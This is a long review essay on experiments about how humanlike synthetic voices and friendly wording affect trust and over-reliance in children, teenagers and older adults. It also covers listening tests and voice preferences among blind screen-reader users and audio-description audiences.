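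*Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023) describes an experiment from Concordia University in which five-year-olds chose a reliable robot over an unreliable person, while three-year-olds had no preference. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, notes that the results were similar for a robot with a humanlike shape and one shaped like a truck. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human. The children favoured whichever had been accurate, and leaned toward the robot when both had been accurate.

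Trust in machines does not rise steadily with age. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* describes an experiment in which 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner. The partner answered correctly several times and then began to make mistakes. The older children were less trusting than both the younger children and the adults, and became even more sceptical after the errors. In Li and colleagues' study, six-year-olds trusted the speaker more than younger children did, but they had not seen it make mistakes. Six- and seven-year-olds may expect machines to be accurate and react strongly when they are not.

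The way researchers measure trust also affects the result, according to the review *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*. It found that children trusted humans more in some situations and robots as much or more in others. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) had preschool and school-age children play with either a human or a humanoid robot and found no substantial difference in trust.

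These findings are reassuring about machines that make obvious mistakes, but a modern chatbot seldom misnames familiar objects. Its errors are usually on subjects the child knows little about, so the child cannot notice them. A child who has heard an assistant answer twenty questions correctly has good grounds to believe its next answer, and will believe it even if it is wrong. A more accurate assistant would make fewer such mistakes, but the child would have more reason to believe those it still made.

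### What children think is speaking

Children often describe voice assistants as adults would describe people. Li and colleagues cite research on children aged three to ten, which found that 93% considered voice assistants intelligent, 89% thought an assistant could teach them things and 65% said it could be their friend. Danovitch told MIT Technology Review that her son had believed a tiny woman called Alexa lived in the kitchen.

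People can talk about a machine this way without confusing it with a person. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024) had American adults and children aged 7 to 12 talk to a human experimenter and to an Amazon Echo. The experimenter and the Echo followed the same script and made the same planned mistakes. Afterwards, children were no more likely than adults to say that Alexa seemed like a real person, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

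The children raised their pitch when addressing Alexa, more than the adults did, and raised it further after the device misheard them. The researchers think children expect to be misunderstood because speech recognition makes more mistakes with their voices. If so, these children were treating the device as a poor listener rather than as another person.

Children can also find a character convincing without believing it is real. In *Lilo* (2026), a study of a chat system with simulated child characters, participants described the characters as credible while knowing they were artificial, and saw no contradiction.

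Believing that a machine has a mind may make young children better at deciding when to trust it. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes two experiments by Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman. In one, 60 three-year-olds watched two small humanoid robots, one accurate and one inaccurate. The children preferred to learn from the accurate robot, especially if they believed the robots could think and make decisions. In the other, 47 three-year-olds watched two faceless machines with the same robotic voice. They recognised which machine had been right, but did not consistently trust it afterwards.

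Because the voice stayed the same, something else must explain the difference. The robots' bodies may be the reason, but the robots also interacted with a woman on screen, whereas a hand pulled a string to make the faceless machines talk. Each experiment also tested different children, who were not randomly assigned between the experiments. Geng and colleagues' preschoolers did keep track of a voice assistant's accuracy, but they were somewhat older, and the researchers had interviewed them beforehand about what the assistant could think and do, which may have encouraged them to treat it as having a mind.

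Children's judgments of a robot also depend on the kind of mind it appears to have. In *The Minds That Matter*, children judged a robot that could think as intelligent and wanted to learn from it, but judged a robot with feelings as well-meaning. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar divide in how adults relied on ChatGPT.

*Lilo* cites work by Xu and colleagues that links AI-generated speech to children's belief that an agent can feel emotions or sensations. Even if a humanlike voice strengthens that belief, children may not accept more of the agent's answers. They might confide in it more or find it harder to switch the agent off, and a test about the names of objects would not measure either effect.

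### The few experiments that change the voice

Very few experiments with children vary how natural or expressive a machine sounds. Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, come closest to isolating the voice. In their study, 45 children, about five years old on average, listened to a picture-book story from Tega, a furry red robot a little like the AI toys now on sale. An actress recorded Tega's speech twice, once expressively and once imitating the flat intonation of a text-to-speech program. The story and the robot's movements were the same in both versions.

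Children said they liked both versions of the robot about equally. On a test of six words, those who heard the expressive voice got 3.8 right on average and those who heard the flat voice got 4.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. But facial-analysis software scored the children who heard the expressive voice as more engaged, and they used more of the robot's phrases when they retold the story to a puppet. They also told longer versions four to six weeks later.

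The experiment supports using expressive voices for storytelling, but it doesn't show whether they make children more gullible. Children who absorb more of a story may also absorb more of its mistakes, but the researchers didn't plant any mistakes in this story to test that. The experiment was also exploratory, with many measures and about 22 children in each group, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

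Goossens, Aarts and Vogt (2019), in *Storytelling with a social robot*, found no such benefit. Their robot used either its standard flat synthetic voice or a recorded human voice raised in pitch. In three sessions, 34 children aged four to six, who were learning Dutch as a second language, listened to the robot begin a story and then finished it themselves. The voice did not significantly affect the length of the children's stories, their use of new words or their engagement.

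However, the children in the synthetic-voice group happened by chance to have better Dutch, averaging 23.6 out of 30 on a vocabulary test against 19.6 in the other group. Children with higher scores told longer stories, so this imbalance may have hidden an advantage of the human voice. Goossens and colleagues also question the positive result from Tega, because a later test found that the software used to measure engagement identified natural facial expressions correctly only 55% of the time.

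Goossens and colleagues cite an experiment in which children enjoyed a robot more when it used an expressive voice and gestures, but found the less expressive robot easier to understand.

Other experiments with children are related but do not test whether a humanlike voice affects trust. *Calming Robot Pitches?* (2026) concerns the effect of a robot's pitch on children's stress. Kory Westlund and colleagues mention an earlier study in which children were more willing to trust new information from a robot whose nonverbal behaviour responded to their own, but that effect of social behaviour might occur with any voice.

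No experiment here gave children wrong answers in both a humanlike and a machine-like voice, so the effect of a humanlike voice on over-reliance remains unknown. Most of the experiments tested 30 to 180 children, probably too few to show whether a voice affects children more than adults.

### Friendly wording and a flawed suggestion

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, varied an AI's wording instead of its voice. Twelve children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game in which an AI agent made suggestions in on-screen dialogue. A partner-like version used phrases such as "Let's take a look together", a tool-like version avoided friendly or emotional language, and a third switched between the two. At one point, every version gave the same partly wrong suggestion, and the child could accept it, question it or look for more evidence.

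Only one child accepted the suggestion, while five questioned it and three looked for evidence. All four children with the partner-like agent questioned the suggestion, so friendly wording did not stop them from disagreeing. Average trust ratings were almost the same for the three versions (3.25, 3.25 and 3.50).

With so few children, these results provide almost no evidence about which style is safer. The overall acceptance rate was one in nine recorded choices, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in two. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues say four children used each version but list five outcomes for the tool-like one: two children who looked for evidence, one who questioned the suggestion and two who made no choice.

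The game's design may have encouraged doubt. Children read a card about the topic and made their own judgment before the AI made its suggestion, and two of their three options involved checking or challenging it. A child who asks a smart speaker a question at home gets one answer and no prompt to doubt it. If this difference explains the low acceptance rate, a similar prompt might help children whatever the voice sounds like.

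### Adolescents

Teenagers use chatbots heavily, but there is less experimental evidence about their trust than about preschoolers'. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school students and interviewed some of them in depth. The interviewees generally reported fairly high trust in AI and tended to overestimate how well they understood it. They mostly used chatbots for schoolwork, such as finding information and polishing their writing, and treated them more as tools than as friends. The researchers did not find the strong emotional trust that some news reports describe.

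Students with more psychological resilience (the ability to adapt and recover from difficulty) trusted chatbots more. This goes against the idea that trust in AI is mainly a sign of vulnerability. But the questionnaire combined items about a chatbot's competence with items about its good intentions and being able to "depend on it completely", so a high score could reflect sensible confidence or a less healthy kind of trust.

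The survey also can't show whether these students would follow a wrong answer, or whether a humanlike voice would make them more likely to. Results from younger children are a poor guide, because a 14-year-old knows far more about computers than a five-year-old and may ask a chatbot more personal questions. A test for this age group would need to include advice about friendships or health as well as homework, since a teenager who treats a chatbot as a tool for essays may treat it differently when upset.

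## Experiments with older adults

The most direct comparison of ages gives little support for the common assumption that older adults are easily fooled by a talking machine. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,485 participants from the 2024 chatbot experiment in which some people only read the answers and others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. It groups them by generation: Gen Z (aged 18 to 26), Millennials (27 to 42), Gen X (43 to 57) and Baby Boomers (58 to 77).

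The researchers found no sign that the voice's small effects on anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy differed between generations. Gen Z scored the system about 1.6 points lower than Baby Boomers on the 25-point anthropomorphism scale, while adding speech raised scores by only about 0.5 points. The gap between generations is a baseline difference, so it doesn't show that older people are more susceptible to the voice.

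Gen Z found the system least trustworthy and Gen X found it most trustworthy, so trust did not rise steadily with age either. Baby Boomers anthropomorphized the system more than average, yet they rated its answers as less accurate than Millennials and Gen X did. All the answers were correct, so if anything Baby Boomers were too sceptical.

Older participants were also more likely to say they would check answers about medication and health disorders, which could do them the most harm, and less likely to say so for cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people see more risk in medical answers because they are more likely to have a health condition and take several medicines.

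However, the experiment could have missed a difference between generations even if speech had affected Baby Boomers twice as much as Gen Z. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the voice would have had to raise Baby Boomers' anthropomorphism scores by about 1.8 points more than Gen Z's. That is more than three times the voice's average effect. Even a doubled effect on Baby Boomers would have been small on a 25-point scale.

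The experiment also tested speech itself rather than how human it sounded, and participants neither asked about their own medicines nor had a conversation with the system. None of the answers was wrong, so the experiment could not show over-reliance. All participants took part online, had used voice technology before and reported no hearing disorder. The sample therefore left out people who are more likely to be the concern with humanlike voices, such as an 85-year-old who has never spoken to a computer.

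A comparison made at one time cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up with different technology. Gen Z stood out from the other three generations on several ratings, perhaps because young people are used to AI and its mistakes. If so, they may stay sceptical as they age, and the older adults of 2070 could differ a good deal from today's.

Cohn and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results on age and trust. In one, young people trusted voice assistants more than middle-aged people did, while in another, older adults trusted a virtual clinician more than younger adults did. A study of imagined journeys in self-driving cars is more relevant to over-reliance. Younger and older adults trusted the cars about equally overall, but younger adults lowered their trust more when the technology failed. If the same is true of AI advice, older people may be slower to stop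 trusting a system that makes mistakes, whatever its voice sounds like.

### Four voices giving medical advice

Goodman's doctoral research at North Carolina State University, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, compared 77 adults aged 18 to 29 with 73 aged 65 to 78 and varied the sound of a voice assistant. For each of 24 cases, participants read a description of a patient's symptoms and three possible diagnoses. The assistant then named one diagnosis and recommended immediate care, an appointment or self-care, always in the same sentence format.

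Goodman made four voices from two of Amazon's neural voices, one male and one female. For the older-sounding versions, Goodman slowed the speech by 15%, lowered the pitch and added a slight tremor. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow each recommendation, and filled in a trust questionnaire after six cases with each voice. The ratings and questionnaire measure intentions and attitudes, not behaviour.

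Older participants said they were more likely to follow the advice, averaging 6.07 on a seven-point scale against 5.40 for younger participants. Yet the two groups' trust scores were about the same, at 3.25 and 3.16 out of 5. Older participants trusted all four voices about equally. Their average intention to follow the advice varied by about 0.2 points between voices, compared with 0.3 points for younger participants, and both differences were less than half the gap between the age groups.

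Older participants in this experiment therefore resemble the invented group B, which relied more on advice regardless of the voice. But age may not be the only reason for the gap between older and younger participants, because the younger ones came from a university research pool and took part for course credit, while the older ones came from a recruitment company and received $50. The average of 6.07 out of 7 was also already so high that a more appealing voice could do little to raise it.

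Older participants were more willing to follow advice overall, but their willingness depended on the advice. They were more willing to seek immediate care when advised to (6.37) than to treat the problem at home (5.59). Younger participants made less of a distinction (5.41 and 5.20). This fits the caution about medical answers in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. But Goodman did not compare responses to right and wrong advice, so the results can't show whether older people would have followed more of the wrong recommendations.

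The voices differed in apparent gender and age, but all were made with modern neural synthesis, and even the "older" ones sounded only about 40 to most listeners. The younger male voice had slightly higher trust ratings than two of the others. It also received seven of the eight comments that a voice seemed human-like and the fewest comments that it sounded artificial. Its humanlike sound could have slightly increased trust, but the comments were optional and few, and participants may have liked the voice for other reasons.

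For *'No, not that voice again!'* (2025), Pradhan, Erete and colleagues invited older adults to customize an assistant's humanlike characteristics. Participants revealed stereotypes about age, gender and race, so two equally humanlike voices may make quite different impressions on the same listener.

### Friendly wording and a medical title

Changing what an assistant says has clearer effects on older adults' ratings than changing how it sounds. In an experiment in Panzhihua, China, 106 adults aged 61 to 84 (average 71.8) asked a smart speaker scripted questions about diet, exercise and colds. The experimenter secretly controlled the speaker and played recorded answers in a synthetic female voice. Some participants heard businesslike answers, while others heard similar information with small talk, caring remarks and encouragement.

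Each participant also met the assistant in two roles, as "Xiao Li", who had an ordinary job, and as "Doctor Li", who had a medical background. Each role had a cartoon portrait and a card stating her occupation. Participants rated the friendlier assistant and Doctor Li higher on ability and integrity, even though Doctor Li gave the same answers as Xiao Li. The experiment measured trust with a questionnaire and did not test whether participants would act on the advice.

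The effect of friendliness depended on familiarity with technology. Participants who never used digital devices rated the businesslike assistant's integrity lowest, and daily users rated it highest. With the friendly assistant, this difference disappeared. Friendly wording therefore seems to have made more difference to inexperienced people. A larger effect on one group is the kind of result that would show susceptibility, but this one came from wording rather than voice, and the groups differed in experience rather than age.

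*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) also kept the voice constant and varied only the wording. The study showed 140 older Americans (average age 66) illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant called Robin reminded an older man to do something or warned him of an emergency, and then explained why. Each participant heard one of four versions of Robin: agreeable, disagreeable, extraverted or reserved. For example, the agreeable Robin suggested that a reminder to take out the trash "might be helpful", while the disagreeable one told the man to "take it out now".

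Participants rated the agreeable Robin higher than the disagreeable one on six of seven measures, including trust and reliance. The study measured reliance with a questionnaire because participants watched scenes about someone else and had no decisions to make. The extraverted and reserved versions did not differ reliably on any measure overall.

The experiment had no neutral version of Robin to compare with the agreeable and disagreeable ones, so the difference may show that older people dislike being ordered about rather than that they like warmth. It also had no younger group for comparison. Agreeable wording did not make Robin seem more intelligent, and perceived intelligence was the quality associated with following advice in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment. Older adults might therefore rate an agreeable assistant more highly without changing many of their decisions.

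Mathur and colleagues also varied the evidence in Robin's explanations, which cited either earlier conversations with the man or live data from sensors in his home. When Robin was reserved, participants trusted explanations based on live data more, by about 0.3 points out of 5. When Robin was extraverted, the source made no detectable difference. Enthusiastic wording may distract people from the reasons behind a recommendation, which could matter more for safety than whether it raises trust on average.

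An experiment that Cohn and colleagues cite suggests that age can affect how people respond to a voice assistant's wording. Adults aged 65 to 80 were more willing to accept an assistant when it spoke informally, while formality made no difference to those aged 50 to 64. Again, the experiment measured what people said about the assistant, not whether they would follow bad advice from it.

### Telling synthetic speech from human speech

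Older listeners are worse than younger ones at recognising synthetic speech, at least with neural voices from a few years ago. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, Herrmann and Cui (2025) played sentences to 58 adults aged 22 to 38 and 60 aged 54 to 79, and asked whether each speaker was a human or a computer. Half the voices were recordings of people and half came from Google's WaveNet. The two groups judged the human voices about equally well, but the older group more often mistook a WaveNet voice for a person.

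Trouble understanding the words can't explain the age gap, because the researchers counted only sentences that participants had typed out correctly. High-frequency hearing loss, which is common with age, was another possible explanation, since the cues that distinguish synthetic speech from human speech may be at high frequencies. Herrmann and Cui tested this by removing the sound above about 4 kHz for some listeners. The filter did not bring younger listeners down to the older listeners' level, as it should have if high-frequency hearing explained the gap.

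In a second experiment, 75 younger and 86 middle-aged and older adults also heard an actress speak neutral words in different emotional tones and named the emotion. In both age groups, people who were better at this task were also better at recognising synthetic speech. The older group did worse at both tasks, and the ability to hear emotion explained part of the age gap in recognising synthetic speech. Hearing, tested with spoken digits in noise, had a small effect on recognition but did not explain the gap. Experience with voice assistants had no detectable effect.

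The gap between younger and older listeners was large in this second experiment. If scores followed a bell curve, about five in six younger listeners did better than the average older one. A gap remained after Herrmann and Cui accounted for emotion recognition, hearing and experience, so something else about age must also contribute.

They excluded people who used hearing aids, so their results apply mainly to mild hearing loss. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav et al., 2026) tested people with a wider range of hearing, though not older adults in particular. When only the sound of a video was fake, 15 hard-of-hearing participants spotted it 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for hearing participants. Accuracy was 79.4% among people with cochlear implants and 41.2% among d/Deaf participants. Severe hearing loss can make synthetic speech harder to detect, but the milder loss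 common in later life does not seem to be the main reason for the age gap.

It is less clear whether the gap persists with the newest voices. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller and Pizzi, 2021) found that older players of an online listening game were fooled more often. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the game with 1,768 people and 138 newer and older speech systems, and found no meaningful trend in accuracy with age. But the age brackets it reports run only from 18 to 49, so the result provides no evidence about people in their seventies.

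Synthetic voices from commercial companies were among the hardest to detect in the 2026 game. Players correctly identified them as fake 61.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If synthetic voices improve until nobody can tell them from real ones, younger people will lose their advantage over older people in detecting them.

Failing to recognise a synthetic voice is most dangerous when the listener expects a person, as in a scam call that uses a cloned voice. Someone who asks Alexa about a medicine already knows that a machine is answering. Older people's difficulty in detecting synthetic voices therefore doesn't show that they rely too much on assistants.

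Older listeners may be less susceptible to further improvements in a synthetic voice if they already hear a fairly good one as human. Someone who picks up less emotion from tone might also be less moved by an expressive voice. These are only possibilities, because Herrmann and Cui did not measure trust or give any advice. Their results do suggest that making a voice slightly artificial would be an unreliable way to tell older listeners that it belongs to a machine.

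### Age, experience, loneliness and cognitive impairment

Many worries about older users concern conditions that become more common with age, not age itself. Unfamiliarity with AI is one of them, but it does not always come with age. Goodman's older participants used voice assistants more often than the students did, and for more kinds of task. How often participants used assistants was unrelated to how much they trusted the four voices. In Panzhihua, where nobody had used a smart speaker before, people who used digital devices more often gave the assistant higher ratings. Inexperience may therefore lead to too little trust at first. None of these experiments followed inexperienced users long enough to show whether they later came to trust an assistant too much.

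There is less evidence on isolation. Zou and Huang's survey linked loneliness to empathy with AI characters, but it did not vary the voice. The Panzhihua researchers found no significant effect of living situation on ratings of the assistant, but people who live alone are not necessarily lonely, and a few scripted questions about diet provide little companionship. To find out whether loneliness makes people more susceptible, researchers would have to play humanlike and machine-like voices to lonely and less lonely people of the same age and measure both over-reliance and attachment.

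Cognitive impairment is a separate risk. Goodman gave participants an attention test in which they had to respond to a word's meaning and ignore its position on the screen. The older group did worse, but scores were not significantly related to trust or to intentions to follow the advice. This result is somewhat reassuring about the ordinary changes of healthy ageing, but very little can be inferred from it about dementia, which can affect memory and judgment far more severely.

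These experiments provide no direct evidence about people with dementia. Herrmann and Cui excluded anyone who reported a history of neurological disease, and the Panzhihua experimenter talked with participants beforehand to check that their cognition seemed normal. Goodman and Mathur and colleagues did not set out to study cognitive impairment, and people with advanced dementia would have struggled with their online tasks.

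There are good reasons to test people with dementia separately. A person with memory loss may forget between conversations that the speaker is a machine, or that it gave bad advice the day before. They may also be unable to check an answer they doubt. A humanlike voice could add to the confusion, but a strange mechanical voice might also confuse or frighten them. Researchers would need to compare the two voices with people at different stages of dementia, because a healthy 80-year-old may have less trouble with either than a 60-year-old whose memory is failing.

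## Listening tests: where natural speech helps access and where it does not

Making AI voices less humanlike could make life harder for people who rely on listening, depending on what they are listening to. Many experienced blind users choose a robotic voice for their computer but prefer a person to describe films. Listening tests help explain this because they separately measure several things people tend to group together as "voice quality".

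### What listening tests measure

Intelligibility is how well a listener can identify the words. Researchers may play a single word and ask which of six rhyming words it was, or have listeners type out a sentence. Some use grammatical but meaningless sentences, so that listeners can't guess a word from its context. Comprehension is how well the listener grasps the meaning, which researchers test with questions about a passage.

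Researchers test how fast a listener can follow speech by speeding it up until the listener starts making mistakes. They usually measure listening effort (how hard someone has to work to follow a voice) and pleasantness by asking for ratings. Listeners often give these ratings after hearing a voice for a few minutes or less, so the ratings are a weak guide to how it feels after a day's work.

A voice can make single words harder to identify without making a passage harder to understand. Papadopoulos and Koustriava (2015), in *Comprehension of Synthetic and Natural Speech*, cite earlier research in which visually impaired people correctly identified 99.2% of single words in natural speech but only 89.9% in synthetic speech. They played two passages from a history book to 20 visually impaired young adults, one in each kind of voice. The listeners correctly judged an average of 7.1 out of 10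 statements after the natural speech and 7.3 after the synthetic speech. A group of 65 sighted young adults averaged about 7.5 with both.

The researchers think context helped people work out words they had not heard clearly. But the study had only 20 visually impaired listeners, so it could have missed a difference of about one statement in ten. Intelligibility still matters a great deal for phone numbers, unfamiliar names and medicine doses, because context can't help much with these.

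### How fast blind and sighted people can listen

*A Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) tested 453 online volunteers, including 143 with visual impairments, using the voice of Apple's VoiceOver screen reader. Each person completed 18 tasks in three sets of six. The tasks were to identify rhyming words, type out short sentences and answer simple questions such as "Do all animals speak fluent French?" Anyone who got a whole set right, apart from small typing errors, heard the next set faster, and everyone else heard it slower.

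On average, the visually impaired participants could follow synthetic speech at 334 words a minute and the sighted participants at 297. Both rates are much faster than the 120 to 180 words a minute at which people normally speak.

Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, kept the test online for a year, bringing the total to 1,409 people. The gap almost disappeared, with averages of 301 and 297 words a minute. The likely reason is that the researchers had sought out blind people for the first study but did no targeted recruiting afterwards. Comparing the two sets of figures shows that the additional volunteers included 125 people with visual impairments, but only seven who said they were blind and practically no screen-reader users.

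Experience with fast synthetic speech therefore seems to matter more than poor eyesight. In the larger study, 20 of the 108 blind participants (19%) answered everything correctly at one of the two highest speeds, compared with 2.5% of sighted participants.

In the larger study's model, each extra year of screen-reader use is associated with a listening rate almost two points higher on VoiceOver's 100-point speed scale for a 20-year-old, but with almost no increase for a 50-year-old. People who started using a screen reader later in life also tended to have lower listening rates. These are correlations, and people who find fast speech easy may be more likely to keep using a screen reader.

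Both studies measured the fastest speed at which people could understand short sentences, which may be well above the speed they would choose for an hour's reading. Both also used a single voice, so they can't show whether a more humanlike voice would be easier or harder to follow at high speeds.

### Which voices remain clear at high speed

*On the Intelligibility of Fast Synthesized Speech for Individuals with Early-Onset Blindness* (Stent, Syrdal and Mishra, 2011) compared two rule-based formant synthesisers with two unit-selection synthesisers, which use recorded speech. The 36 participants, who had all become blind before the age of seven, typed out meaningless sentences spoken at 300 to 550 words a minute.

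The male voice of one formant synthesiser did best, with accuracy above 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) at every speed. But the other formant synthesiser did less well, and the overall difference between the two kinds of synthesis was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The result is stronger evidence for choosing a particular voice than for using robotic voices in general.

Listeners who already knew a synthesiser lost less accuracy, or none, as it sped up. People may therefore struggle with a new voice at first because they aren't used to it, not because of how it sounds. Replacing a voice that someone has used for years could make their computer harder to use for a while.

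Moos and Trouvain (2007), in *Comprehension of Ultra-Fast Speech*, found that the best voice depends on the listener. They compared fast formant synthesis with time-compressed recordings of natural speech. Sighted people understood the formant synthesis worst, while blind people who used speech synthesis every day understood it best. The blind group also listened at higher speeds (17 to 22 syllables a second, compared with 9 to 14 for the sighted group), which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a company that tested fast voices only on sighted people could easily choose the wrong one for blind users.

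### Why many screen-reader users prefer a robotic voice

In *Text-to-speech for individuals with vision loss* (2016), Podsiadło and Chahar of Google report on 14 focus groups and individual listening tests with 90 visually impaired people in England, the United States and Spain who used synthetic speech daily. For practical tasks such as finding a setting, writing a message or filling in a spreadsheet, they cared most about efficiency. They wanted a voice that stayed intelligible at high speed and started speaking instantly, and they didn't mind if it sounded robotic.

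Small delays matter because a screen reader speaks constantly. A blind person moving through a menu may hear the first syllable of each item and skip to the next, hundreds of times a day.

Participants in the focus groups also preferred speech that was robotic throughout to speech that sounded human only some of the time. A misplaced emphasis draws the listener's attention away from the words and toward the voice.

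The listening tests covered 95 candidate voices, but the samples were mostly recordings of professional actors, so the ratings don't compare robotic voices with human ones. Participants rated calm, mature voices with little emotion highest, and only two younger-sounding voices reached the top 20. They disliked dramatic voices that reminded the researchers of a radio DJ or a children's storyteller, so even a human voice can be too expressive for a screen reader.

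*The State of Modern AI Text To Speech Systems for Screen Reader Users* (2026), a blind programmer's January post on the blog Sam's Stuff, reports that most blind users in the English-speaking West prefer Eloquence, a voice last updated in 2003. It also reports that many listen at 800 to 900 words a minute, far above the speeds Stent and colleagues tested. Moos and Trouvain's experiment makes this more plausible, because its fastest speech works out at nearly 900 English words a minute, at about one and a half syllables a word. But skimming familiar menus at a chosen speed doesn't require catching every word.

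The programmer tried to add two small neural voices, Supertonic and Kitten TTS, to the NVDA screen reader and found four problems:

- **Accuracy:** Both voices skipped words, misread numbers and cut off short utterances.
- **Delay:** Both needed a whole chunk of text before they could start generating speech, while screen-reader users constantly interrupt and jump ahead.
- **Control:** Older synthesisers let users adjust pitch, speed, roughness and much else, and can change the voice automatically to signal formatting. The neural voices offered only basic and erratic control of speed.
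- **Upkeep:** Kitten TTS depended on about 103 other software packages and Supertonic on just over 30, which slowed the screen reader down and added security risks.

Skipped words and misread numbers are the most serious of these. A sighted user might notice when an app reads £1,500 as £15,000, but a blind user may have no reason to doubt it. The programmer thinks accuracy has suffered because developers aimed for natural, conversational speech, but a test of two models can't establish that.

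A neural voice could sound human and still avoid all four problems if it were fast, accurate and adjustable. There seems to have been some progress since. A commenter in the *General TTS Discussion Thread* on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, describes newer small models, including Supertonic-3, as expressive and responsive on ordinary processors. The commenter still wanted an app that would make such voices available to VoiceOver.

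People also still use older voices because they work well. *In-Process 17th July 2023*, a post by NVDA's maker, NV Access, describes the open-source synthesiser eSpeak NG as very responsive and Eloquence as popular, especially among people who have used other screen readers.

### Audio description

Audio description is spoken commentary on what happens on screen, delivered during gaps in a film's dialogue. Most blind people prefer a human voice for it. Fernández-Torné and Matamala (2015), in *Text-to-speech vs. human voiced audio descriptions*, played 67 blind and partially sighted people clips of about three minutes from the Catalan dub of the film *Closer*. Each person heard two human and two synthetic voices and rated them on several five-point scales, including naturalness, pleasantness and listening effort.

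The human voices scored higher than the synthetic ones on every scale. On listening effort, where a higher score meant the voice would be less tiring over a long period, the male human voice scored 4.6 and the synthetic voices scored 3.8 and 3.7. When asked directly, 81% of participants preferred a human describer and 1% preferred a synthetic one.

Yet 94% accepted synthetic speech as an alternative. A third of all participants said their main reason was that it would increase the amount of audio description. Describing a film and recording the description take time and money, so viewers may otherwise get no description. Forty-eight participants would accept synthetic voices in documentaries and 49 in films, but only 24 in live plays.

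These voices predate neural synthesis. *Synthetic Speech for Audio Description* (2024), from the British sight-loss charity RNIB, tested more recent ones. Its 37 survey respondents, 27 of them blind, watched six television clips and were not told at first that the describer's voice was synthetic. They rated each voice from 0 to 10 for intelligibility, naturalness, timing and emphasis, and emotional tone, and RNIB converted the average to a score out of 100.

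The clips averaged 75.5, ranging from 68.6 for a rugby match to 82.8 for a documentary about Russia's neighbours. The published breakdown implies average ratings of about 8.4 out of 10 for intelligibility and 7.2 for both naturalness and emotional tone. People could understand the voices well, but the voices did not always suit the programme. Participants in a separate focus group of seven blind people thought the rugby describer sounded bored, and one fondly remembered a human describer who laughed when something unexpected happened in a play.

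Respondents who said they would not use synthetic audio description rated the voices 73.8 on average, not much lower than the 77.5 from those who would. Some of the resistance may therefore come from knowing that a voice is synthetic, or from experience of worse voices. Two respondents objected partly because narrators might lose work. The clips lasted less than two minutes each, and a voice that seems fine for that long may grate over a whole film. RNIB did not include a human describer for comparison, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the gap in the Catalan study has closed. RNIB concludes that most users still prefer human narration, especially for drama.

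With synthetic speech, viewers can change the describer's voice, which they cannot do with a recording. *Describe Now* (2024) studied descriptions that blind and low-vision viewers could request as they watched. Several participants liked being able to switch between male and female voices to suit the content, but others found the voices monotonous for entertainment.

### Long reading and tiredness

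Podsiadło and Chahar's focus groups wanted a pleasant voice with natural intonation for books and news, because it took less effort to follow. Every participant said they used synthetic speech for a book only when no recorded audiobook was available. But they preferred a neutral reading to an acted one, because it let them imagine the emotions themselves, much as sighted people do when they read silently.

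A neutral voice can still vary its pitch and emphasis to fit the sentence, unlike a monotone. For *VoxVista* (2026), Prakash, Nayak and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced blind users about online discussions. Twelve said monotonous narration made it harder to pick out important information, and ten described mental fatigue. Five tried to add the missing emphasis in their heads, which was also tiring. The interviewers asked specifically about monotonous speech and fatigue, so fewer users might have mentioned these problems unprompted.

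Prakash and colleagues then had 20 other blind people listen to comment threads read by a "robotic" voice, by a single "natural" voice, and by a system that gave each commenter a different natural voice. Participants rated the multi-voice system highest, the single natural voice second and the robotic voice lowest.

This result does not necessarily contradict the preference for robotic voices, because the researchers fixed the speed at 140 words a minute. That is less than half the average maximum for visually impaired people in the 2018 listening-rate study, and too slow to show a robotic voice's main advantage. The labels are also questionable. The "robotic" voice was one of Microsoft's OneCore voices, which NV Access calls relatively natural, while the "natural" one ran on an older Microsoft speech system that can also use downloaded voices. Participants clearly preferred one voice, but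 it is hard to know how much more humanlike it was than the other.

None of these studies measured tiredness over hours of listening. Researchers could test this by having people listen to each voice for an afternoon and checking whether their comprehension fell, but studies using short clips and ratings are much cheaper.

### New users, older listeners and people with other disabilities

People who have recently lost their sight tend to want a more natural voice at close to normal speed. Bragg and colleagues describe this pattern, as do Podsiadło and Chahar, who think a humanlike voice makes synthetic speech less intimidating for someone who is also learning a new way to use a computer. Preferences may change with practice, so a voice that helps people in the first month could hinder them five years later.

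The evidence on older listeners is mixed. Papadopoulos and Koustriava cite research in which older adults had more trouble than younger ones with synthetic speech, and other research in which age made no difference among people with visual impairments, perhaps because experience offset the effects of age. In Stent and colleagues' experiment, participants over 51 were the least accurate, and their accuracy fell fastest as the speech sped up.

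Clear speech could matter even more to people with hearing loss, but these studies can't show whether natural speech helps them. Papadopoulos and Koustriava excluded people with hearing impairments, as did Bragg and colleagues. A natural voice may help these listeners by putting stress and pauses where they expect them. It may also hinder them if it copies the way people run words together or let their voices drop at the end of a sentence. A proper test would measure participants' hearing and compare natural and machine-like voices at the same loudness and speed.

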